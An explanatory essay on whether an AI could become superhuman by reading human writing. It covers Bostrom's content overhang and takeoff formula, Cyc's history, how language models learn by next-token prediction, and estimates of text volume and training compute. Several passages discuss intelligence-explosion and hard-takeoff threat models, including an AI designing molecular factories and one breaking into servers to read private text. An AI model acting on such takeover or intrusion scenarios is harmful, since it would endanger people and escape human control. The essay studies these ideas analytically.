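# Whether an AI could become superhuman by reading what humans have written

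## The claim that an AI could teach itself from human writing

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts with modest ability but can improve itself. Writers on the dangers of AI have discussed such systems since about 2000, mainly because one might surpass human ability before anyone is ready for it. Reading is one way it might improve that much. Humans have written down a great deal of what they know, and the written record (all the text that humans have produced and kept, public or private) is far too long for any person to read. A machine that could read it with understanding might finish in weeks and then know more than anyone alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). If Bostrom is right, a system that looks harmless could be dangerous a month later, even if nobody had invented anything new in that time.

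### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made a related argument earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that later writers developed.

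Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, and it leaves open how a lesser machine would get that far. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the lesser machine. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits Yudkowsky with the term and describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by rewriting itself many times. An early message by Yudkowsky, *Re: seed AI*, defines the term more briefly as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

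Bostrom distinguishes a seed AI, which rewrites its own code, from Turing's "child machine", whose design stays more or less fixed while it takes in content. A machine that only read would be closer to the child machine. But reading and rewriting code can each help the other, since the written record includes textbooks and papers on how to build AI.

Human history is the one good precedent for large gains from content alone. Yudkowsky pointed out in early work on seed AI that human brains have changed very little in the last 50,000 years or so, while human knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate because knowing more makes it easier to learn more. Yudkowsky classed this as weak self-improvement, since the learner stays the same, and expected much more from strong self-improvement, in which each gain also makes the learner better.

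Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", later debated the economist Robin Hanson, partly about whether human-made content would matter much to AI. A contributor to the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sided with Hanson on this point because the machine-learning systems then causing excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts. The contributor also thought it reasonable to postpone judgment. So human writing may have turned out to matter more than Yudkowsky expected.

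### Bostrom's formula and the library

Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion concerns what people now call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book, and Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), gives the three speeds that Bostrom distinguishes: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom relates the speed to two quantities:

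Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system smarter. It can come from the system itself, its developers or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for each unit of improvement. If optimization power stays the same and recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the system improves ten times as fast.

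The formula also shows how an explosion could start. If all the effort comes from the system itself, in proportion to its intelligence, then dI/dt = I/R, where I is intelligence and R is recalcitrance. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially as I = Ae^(t/R), where A is the intelligence at the start.

As Grace notes, the formula is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything until somebody says how to measure intelligence and effort, and Bostrom admits that it is only qualitative. But it does help sort the arguments, and the one about reading belongs under recalcitrance.

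Bostrom considers three things that could be improved in a machine of about human level: its algorithms, its hardware and its content, meaning its stored knowledge and skills rather than its core design. He finds it hard to say how difficult it would be to improve the algorithms, so the chapter puts heavy emphasis on content. Even if every attempt to improve the design failed, the system might still become much more capable by learning.

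The passage on content (around page 71) begins with two systems of the time, neither of which understood text as a person does. TextRunner, a research project at the University of Washington, extracted facts from 500 million web pages, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Bostrom then imagines a distant successor that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at something like TextRunner's speed. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers much better but knows much less, so its overall ability to solve problems might be about human level. Within a few weeks it has read and mastered everything in the Library of Congress, and Bostrom judges that it is now at least weakly superintelligent.

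Bostrom uses the term "content overhang" for existing knowledge that an AI has not yet used and could absorb quickly. To absorb it, the machine must be able to understand what it reads and have enough memory to keep it. Bostrom thinks that building a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old is probably as hard as building general AI. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, is low only if the machine reaches human level before it has been given the material, or before it has been able to digest it.

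Human writing is also finite, so reading it can give a system one large gain in ability. After that, the system's progress depends on how well it uses its abilities to improve them further. Yudkowsky (2013) makes this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor. The reaction would grow if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to, was above one, and die away if k was below one.

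Suppose reading a library gives a system one unit of ability, and each gain leads to a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, the further gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total approaches two units. If k is above one, each gain is larger than the last, and the total keeps growing until something else limits it. Whether the same library leads to a limited improvement or an intelligence explosion therefore depends on k.

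Grace reconstructed Bostrom's case for a fairly quick takeoff in ten steps. The passage on content supports only one of them, the claim that recalcitrance will probably drop or hold steady once AI reaches human level. Grace thought the most controversial step was the claim that a high rate of progress at that stage would either be explosive in itself or soon bring the AI to the point where it drives most of its own improvement. Grace did not think the argument as a whole holds.

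Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has made a bolder claim about reading, in less technical detail. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), he said that machines could not yet read with understanding, but that they would, and that very soon afterwards they would have read everything humans ever wrote. Interviewed by Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that an artificial general intelligence past kindergarten reading level "will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". Later in the same interview, however, he expected that people would still have to supply early general systems with much of their knowledge, and that these systems would be far ahead of humans in some respects and stunted in others. The two statements are in tension, though not flatly inconsistent.

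### The argument in steps

Neither Bostrom nor Russell lays the reasoning out as a list. It seems to need at least these premises:

1. The written record holds most of the knowledge that a system would need in order to be highly capable.
2. A machine can come to read that record with understanding.
3. It can read far faster than people do.
4. It retains what it reads, and can find the right piece when it needs it.
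5. What it knows after combining all of this exceeds what any one person knows or can work out.
6. It can act on the result, so that its knowledge turns into performance.

If all six hold, a modest system that learned to read could become more capable than any person, and could do it quickly.

The premise about speed sounds most like a machine's natural strength. The others are more demanding. Writing leaves out tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. In both versions of the story, reading "with understanding" is also harder than it sounds. A ten-year-old who reads a cardiology textbook very fast does not become a cardiologist. Most of the Library of Congress is beyond a ten-year-old, let alone a child in kindergarten, so the machine's comprehension has to improve as it reads, with easy books preparing it for harder ones. Bostrom's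 few weeks must include the time this takes.

Russell's own test of understanding is much stricter than a reading level. In his interview with Ford, he asks for a system that can read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems that aren't multiple choice, giving the derivations that justify its answers. Passing this test would also be evidence for the last premise, though only for the kind of task an exam can set.

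A weakness of the premise about combination is that it compares the AI with one person. Brian Tomasik replies to Bostrom in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet, since people wrote it. A machine that has read everything therefore knows more than any one person, but perhaps not more than all of humanity, and Tomasik doubts that reading alone would let it take over the world. One can answer that humanity's knowledge is spread across billions of people who communicate slowly, and that a single system could notice connections nobody is in a position to see, though how much this would help is an empirical question.

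### Three ways to be superhuman

"More capable than any person" can mean several things, and the argument may succeed for one of them while failing for another.

A system is superhuman in breadth if it knows more fields than any one person. Bostrom's machine is superhuman in this sense once it has read the library. It could discuss tax law, soil chemistry and Byzantine history competently with a specialist in each, even if every specialist knew their own subject better. This requires a written record worth reading and a machine that can read it and remember it well, but no new ideas.

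An AI is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than the best person. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a clear but narrow example. Russell told Ford that it learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level in less than twenty-four hours. It did so by practicing and searching ahead through possible moves, without reading anything. This shows that machines can surpass the best humans without using the written record. Reading every book about chess, however, would not by itself make anyone world champion.

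The hard-takeoff scenario that Yudkowsky sketches depends on an AI discovering things no person has found. In it, an improving AI works out how to predict the structure of proteins, a problem still open in 2013, and uses the answer to design molecular factories. The AI could not have looked up that answer in any book. For reading to get a system this far, either the pieces of a discovery must already be scattered through the written record, or reading must make the system good enough at thinking to find what is missing.

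An AI that is superhuman in one of these senses is not necessarily dangerous. One with only superhuman breadth might just be very good at answering reference questions. Most accounts of catastrophe involve an AI that outwits people or invents things, which requires skill or discovery, and the argument from reading supports those two senses least directly.

### Language models

Bostrom wrote before the development of the language models that now test the argument. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Russell described a neural network to Ford as a complicated circuit with many layers and adjustable connection strengths, which a learning algorithm changes until the circuit tends to give correct predictions on its training examples. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a description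 that fits today's language models.

The model's adjustable numbers are called parameters. The model stores what it learns from reading a book in them and does not keep a separate copy of the book. It reads text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The usual measure of error on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. This error is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average error over a text is called the loss, and lower is better. Much of the research on what models gain from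 more text, including the work on scaling laws, is about how the loss falls.

After pretraining, developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a test or judge scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is closer to practice than to reading, and it can reward a solution that nobody has written down, as long as there is a way to check it.

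In Bostrom's story, the machine learns to read before it works through what humans have written. A language model learns to read during pretraining, by processing that same writing, so critics doubt that much of the overhang would be left by the time it understands what it reads.

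## How a machine becomes able to read

For decades, researchers hoped to follow Bostrom's order, teaching a machine to read and then giving it the library. They kept running into a circular problem. A machine needs background knowledge to understand a sentence, and the obvious source of that much knowledge is other sentences, which it can't understand yet either.

The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum illustrated the problem in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) with two ordinary sentences. In "The box is in the pen" the pen is an enclosure, and in "The ink is in the pen" it is something to write with. A reader can tell which is meant by knowing roughly how big boxes and pens are, but not from the grammar. A programmer could supply the facts needed for any one passage, but the next page would need different ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that writers assume their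 readers know many hundreds of thousands of such facts, perhaps a few million.

### Interviewing the experts

The most successful programs of the time, expert systems, avoided the circle by staying narrow. Each held the knowledge of one specialty, mostly as if-then rules. Dendral, a Stanford program, used such knowledge to work out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how atoms bond cut that to 14,715,814, and knowledge of mass spectra and basic chemistry cut it to about 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one.

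The rules came from people, and Feigenbaum, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), called the person who collected them a knowledge engineer. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account by developers of Dendral, describes the work as a dialogue between the engineer and a specialist. They first name the relevant concepts and spell out how those concepts relate, and the engineer has to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions. When the program then gets a case wrong, the specialist explains why, and the engineer adds or corrects rules.

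A program with 50 to 1,000 rules could often match an ordinary practitioner at a narrow task. But every rule took up a specialist's time, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a phrase usually credited to Feigenbaum. AI companies still pay specialists for what they know, now mostly in the form of worked examples. The rule-based systems also failed badly outside their specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

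### Cyc

Lenat had already written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb. Both made interesting discoveries and then stalled. Lenat blamed how little knowledge they had at the start, since a learner who knows almost nothing has little to connect new facts to. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand until the program had enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading.

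The staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts it stated than for what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. For a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, they would enter that coke and ore must each be worth less than metal, then generalize this to a rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than the inputs.

The plan depended on reading eventually becoming a faster way to add knowledge than typing. Suppose people can type in h facts a year, and a program that already knows K facts can learn r(K) more each year by reading. Typing stays at roughly the same pace, but r(K) rises with K, because knowing more makes reading easier. Reading overtakes typing once r(K) passes h, and it keeps speeding up. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the typing to take about a decade, two person-centuries of work and $50 million. They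 thought reading would take perhaps another decade, after which the program would have reached the limits of human knowledge and would have to do its own research. Bostrom told a similar story 27 years later, but with a timescale of weeks instead of decades.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, predicted that the crossover would come by the end of 1994, when it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title was "September 1, 1994". Cyc had about half a million entries in 1989, and Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994.

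After a person-century of work, Cyc contained about a million hand-made axioms on some 100,000 concepts by late 1995 (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). That was far short of 50 million, even allowing that the team had rebuilt the system around 1990 and that an "entry" and an "axiom" aren't quite the same unit. The predicted date of the crossover kept moving, and in 2001 Lenat expected Cyc to have learned everything humanity knew by about 2011. *A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007) describes a Northwestern University program that did extend its knowledge base by reading, but only from simplified texts.

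In 2016 a company called Lucid was selling access to Cyc's knowledge. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), one project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and involved adding new information to the knowledge base. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the final total at 2,000 person-years and $200 million for 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project took ten times the labor and four times the money estimated in 1987, and Cyc never came to learn mainly by reading.

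### The dispute of 2008

Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc. In a post called *I Heart Cyc*, Robin Hanson replied that since Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, he ought to take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, which was that architecture (how a program is designed) is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson admitted that people could quarrel with many of Cyc's choices. But he argued that no other source of knowledge was as large and well integrated, and that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import it.

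Yudkowsky replied that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random code and seeing what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc would keep a little simple mathematics but nothing about the real world, because its entries had seemed meaningful only to people reading the English words in them. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, and it still won't know what the capital of France is. On this view, such statements carry no knowledge without the mental machinery that a person brings to them.

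Hanson answered that a person would fail the test too. If you replaced every word a person speaks or hears with a random code, that person couldn't hold a conversation either, but nobody would conclude that the person knew nothing. A commenter then made what now looks like the best point of the discussion, borrowing from cryptography the idea that a long enough coded message has only one sensible decoding. If a database contains only the statement that G1757 is on G1759, that could mean almost anything. If it also contains the shape of G1757's pupils, what pupils are part of, and what eyes do with light, fewer things in the world fit the pattern, until perhaps only cats do.

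The commenters also argued about whether an AI would need Cyc at all. Hanson thought that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to read ordinary human writing, because Cyc was much more structured. One commenter wouldn't take that for granted. Another asked, with some surprise, whether people were imagining an AI that skipped curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Someone else pointed out that Google had already collected the web and scanned many books, and had shown little interest in Cyc. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky said that a fast-learning AI wouldn't have to go through college, because "you can just download it from the Internet".

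The AIs that eventually learned to read did skip Cyc.

### Learning to read by guessing

Consider how a language model learns from this sentence: "Napoleon died in 1821, and Wellington, who outlived him by thirty-one years, died in 1852." Suppose it has processed everything before the final year, and treat "1852" as a single token. (Real models may split it.)

1. The model guesses. Its parameters turn the earlier tokens into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Before training the parameters are random, so with 50,000 tokens to choose from, "1852" gets a probability of about 1 in 50,000.
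2. The training algorithm measures the error, −ln(1/50,000), which is about 10.8.
3. The algorithm adjusts the parameters. For each one it calculates how a tiny change would affect the error, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it: new value = old value − η × (∂error/∂parameter), where η sets the size of the step.

The algorithm raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the correct token is "1852" and a half-trained model gives it a probability of 0.005 and "1815" a probability of 0.05, the score for "1852" goes up in proportion to 0.995 and the score for "1815" goes down in proportion to 0.05. The algorithm then works backward through the network's layers, changing every parameter that contributed to those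 scores.

One such step reduces the error very little. Over very many steps on different sentences, the error on a sentence like this one might fall as follows. The probabilities are made up, but the errors are calculated from them.

| What the model has picked up | Probability of "1852" | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00002 | 10.8 |
| A year often follows "died in" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| The year must come after 1821, and probably before 1900 | 0.006 | 5.1 |
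| When Wellington died, or how to add 31 to 1821 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Grammar and common phrases can only reduce the error to about 6.9 here. To go lower, the model needs something that works like knowledge of the period, and to get near zero it needs either the fact or a way to infer it.

The model could also memorize the sentence. But the same parameters also have to predict every other sentence in the training text, including many about other people who outlived each other by different numbers of years. An adjustment that helps with only one sentence tends to have little lasting effect, while adjustments that help with thousands of sentences add up. So training favors general methods but doesn't guarantee them. Models do memorize passages that recur often, and a model that had memorized Wellington's dates would do as well on this sentence as one that could add. You would have to change the names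 and numbers to tell the two apart.

Cyc could use a sentence only after it had been translated into logical form, and translating it correctly required knowledge that Cyc lacked. Prediction avoids this circularity because a model can learn from a sentence that it mostly doesn't understand. For example, a language model can learn that years follow "died in" without knowing who Napoleon was or what death is. After that, most of its remaining error on such sentences is about which year, so the next adjustments work on that.

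In the same way, a model learns some knowledge that nobody bothers to write down. Writers don't explain that boxes won't fit inside fountain pens. But the sentences after "The box is in the pen" are more likely to mention pigs or a gate, and those after "The ink is in the pen" are more likely to mention paper. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of pen predicts both passages better. Cyc's staff had to enter this kind of knowledge by hand.

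Every language model begins in the condition that was supposed to expose Cyc in Yudkowsky's test, because its tokens are arbitrary numbers. If someone shuffled all the numbers before training, the resulting model would be just as good. Whatever a model learns about cats comes from the pattern of relations among those numbers, much as the commenter suggested.

Not everyone accepts that language models comprehend what they read. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends Lenat's aims and regards the models' common sense as an illusion. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) was still proposing a successor to Cyc in July 2025. Language models do make mistakes that no one with common sense would make. But current ones easily handle the sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum used to show how hard reading was,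 and they can solve unfamiliar exam problems and give the derivations, which is roughly what Russell asked for. Even if their understanding is an illusion, these abilities are most of what the argument from reading requires.

### Architecture or content

The outcome can be read as a win for a simple architecture. The training rule fits on one line, and nobody had to type in facts like Cyc's millions of assertions. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's argument from content would work only if there were no "master trick" for learning or producing content. Next-token prediction looks a lot like a master trick. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but thought it had shown the need to go beyond logic, which is also a judgment about architecture.

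The other interpretation is that vast content was necessary. The same network can't read a word without training text, and capability has risen with the amount of text. Hanson said in 2011 that minds may be useful more because they know many particular things than because they are generally smart, and a language model learns such things from human writing. Lenat's claim that knowing more makes it easier to learn more also describes pretraining quite well.

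Each reading depends on the other. Older language models that only counted which words followed which had plenty of text but never learned to read. A model that looks only at the previous four words sees "thirty-one years, died in" but not the 1821 that came earlier, and no amount of text fixes that.

Neither camp backed neural networks, the method that worked. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who wanted the world to be simpler than it is. In 2008, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that a neural network could learn to play chess from records of winning and losing games. Networks have since done this.

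Yudkowsky had the stronger case in his actual dispute with Hanson. Cyc was the test case, and its stored statements did very little without machinery that could learn from them. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have the wrong content or the wrong format. But Hanson was also partly right, and his point about the importance of content probably matters more for how suddenly an AI could become capable by reading, because a language model has to process much of what humans have written before it can read well.

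## How long it takes to read everything humans have written

The time a language model needs for pretraining limits how suddenly a capable one could appear. A human reader gives a sense of the scale. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Round that to 240, and suppose someone reads for eight hours every day of the year:

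240 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 365 days ≈ 42 million words a year

Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take our reader about 270,000 years to read. According to Education Progress, a website on schooling, people can read at most about 800 words a minute. At that speed, it would still take 80,000 years.

### LeCun's comparison with a child

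Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did a similar sum in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He took 10^13 tokens as a typical training set and got 170,000 years at eight hours a day. Then he compared the text with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second:

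16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

At two bytes per token, the text is 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it. He thought language carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works from words alone.

By 2026 the numbers had changed. In a talk covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and said a four-year-old had seen about the same amount. In the earlier figures, the child had seen 50 times as much. Some of the change probably comes from how text is counted, since a token's number in the vocabulary takes about two bytes to store, while its English letters take four or five. But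 the child's total also fell by a factor of ten, which implies an optic nerve rate of 2 million bytes a second.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge anyway. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already very compressed. "The cup fell off the table and broke" takes fewer than 40 bytes, while watching it happen for two seconds takes 40 million at LeCun's original rate. Most of those 40 million repeat what the eye saw an instant earlier. Children born blind receive none of them and still learn how the world works. I think LeCun is right that the two seconds of vision contain details the sentence leaves out, such as how the cup turned as it fell, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much those details matter.

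It also matters whether a machine can learn from the data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, after spending at least ten years trying it on video. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's new company is working on systems that predict a simplified description of the scene instead.

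### How much text there is

The Educating Silicon blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates the world's text one kind at a time. It estimates that books contain 16 trillion words, based on about 180 million titles at 90,000 words each. The reading times below use the reading rate given above, 42 million words a year.

| Kind of text | Tokens | Time for one person |
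|---|---|---|
| Academic articles | 1 trillion | 19,000 years |
| Print books in the Library of Congress | 4.7 trillion | 83,000 years |
| Every book ever published | 21 trillion | 380,000 years |
| Good public web text | 60–160 trillion | 1–3 million years |
| Stored private messages and email | 1,850 trillion | 33 million years |

The web figure is a crude guess, and the one for private text depends on rough assumptions about how many messages people send and how long companies keep them. Still, the Library of Congress, which Bostrom's imaginary machine reads, is less than a third the size of Llama 3's training set. (The contents differ, of course. Training sets contain a lot of web pages.)

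Getting the text can be harder than reading it. Google has scanned about 40 million books, and the largest pirate library has about 31 million. Even with no overlap, the two collections would cover only about 71 million of the 180 million titles. US federal court records are public, but access costs ten cents a page, and Educating Silicon estimates that downloading them all would cost about $1 billion. Private text is the largest stock by far, but it is stored on the servers of many companies, and even an AI with no scruples about privacy would have to get into those servers to read it.

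### Has the text run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) tried to predict when developers would use up the public text. The 2024 revision estimated that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The median estimate was 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number.

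Epoch AI, the research institute behind the paper, then adjusted for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and the researchers thought developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of it without making the model noticeably worse. But a model also gains something from rereading the same text, so they let repetition multiply the useful amount by up to five. The result was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this counts rereading, the amount of distinct usable text is smaller, perhaps 50 to 200 trillion tokens, which is close to the blog post's guess.

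Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI had already exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the world had reached "peak data".

The training sets that developers have disclosed in 2026 are well short of 300 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Inkling, a model Thinking Machines Lab released in July, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. If training sets had grown by 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens,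 the figure for 2026 would be about 86 trillion. The developers of the strongest models don't publish their totals, so their training sets may be larger.

Growth may also have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. It describes the result as a pause in the growth of pretraining rather than its end.

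### How long training takes

For a machine, the time depends mostly on arithmetic. A good approximation for pretraining is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

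The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a model with 3.3 billion parameters processed 99.8 billion tokens. The formula gives 2.0 × 10^21 operations, about 16 percent below the paper's figure of 2.35 × 10^21.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

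6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train the model, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At the combined rate of 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, the training would take about 5.9 million seconds, or 69 days. The model processed 2.6 million tokens a second. At that rate it could read the Library of Congress in three weeks, every book ever published in three months, and the high-quality part of the public web in nine months to two years.

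Bostrom's figure of a "few weeks" for reading the Library of Congress was therefore about right, at least for a model of this size on this many chips. But his machine could already read when it started, whereas Llama 3 started with random parameters.

Many newer models need far fewer operations for each token. Trinity Large, the model trained on 17 trillion tokens, has 400 billion parameters divided into groups, but it uses only about 13 billion of them on any one token. For such models, N in the formula is the number of parameters used per token. The last column below shows how long each model would take on Meta's 16,000 chips at the same useful speed. These times are only for comparison, since the developers used other hardware and models of this kind are usually harder to run efficiently.

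| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Days on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 69 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 |
| Inkling (2026) | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 20 |

A machine can "read" 300,000 years' worth of text in a few days if it does little enough computation on each token, but small models retain less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found that the smaller one did much worse on tests of knowledge. The developers had expected this because a model with more parameters retains more of what it reads.

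The time needed depends heavily on the size of the model. In their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers would use about one parameter for every 20 tokens, then the standard estimate of the best ratio. At that ratio, a model trained on the whole usable stock of text would have about 20 trillion parameters and need 5 × 10^28 operations, which would take Meta's 16,000 chips about 250 years. A model that used only 13 billion parameters per token could process the same text in about two months, but it would presumably learn much less from it.

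Adding chips shortens the time, but only up to a point. The chips process different passages simultaneously, and the training algorithm then combines the results into one adjustment of the model's parameters. For much of its training, Trinity Large processed 134 million tokens per adjustment, a batch that would take a person more than two years to read. Nothing in one passage could help the model understand another passage in the same batch. Even with batches that large, 17 trillion tokens require at least 127,000 adjustments, one after another. Larger batches would mean fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves each one.

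### Reading without changing the parameters

A trained model can also read a document that a user gives it. It holds the text in its working context, the material it can draw on while answering, and its parameters don't change. Reading this way uses only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so each token takes about a third as much computation as in training.

An AI can also read quickly on modest equipment. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports a test of the smaller DeepSeek model on one server with older AMD chips. The server processed about 10,000 tokens a second, spread over 16 requests, which is equivalent to one 90,000-word book every 12 seconds. A person would need more than six hours to read a book of that length. The requests were much shorter than a book, though, and longer ones tend to slow a model down.

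A model can use what it reads in its context immediately, to answer questions about a new book or compare two contracts, without any further training. But the context is limited. DeepSeek's models have room for a million tokens, or about eight books, so going through the Library of Congress this way would take them nearly five million sessions. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves the text or some notes for it to read again.

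This is the closest current models come to Bostrom's order of events, but their context windows are too small to hold the whole library. To store the books in the parameters, developers have to go back to training, which takes the full six operations per parameter for each token.

### Estimates based on the brain

Other kinds of AI might need less time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive includes an estimate called the "lifetime anchor", which starts from how much computation a person's brain does as they grow up. She took a figure of about 10^15 operations a second from work by Joe Carlsmith. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is about 10^24 operations.

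The lifetime anchor's 10^24 operations are surprisingly few. Meta's 16,000 chips could do them in less than two days, and training Trinity Large took slightly more operations. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She argued that if 10^24 operations were enough, some rich company could already have trained such a system, and none had. She also expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied the total by a factor centered on 1,000. This gives 10^27 operations, or about five years on Meta's chips.

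Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defended a version of the estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks and that nobody has discovered yet, which would explain why no company has used it. He also thinks Cotra's factor should be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is much slower. Carlsmith's figure is for something like the simulation. Byrnes argues that once people understood the algorithm, they could run it directly.

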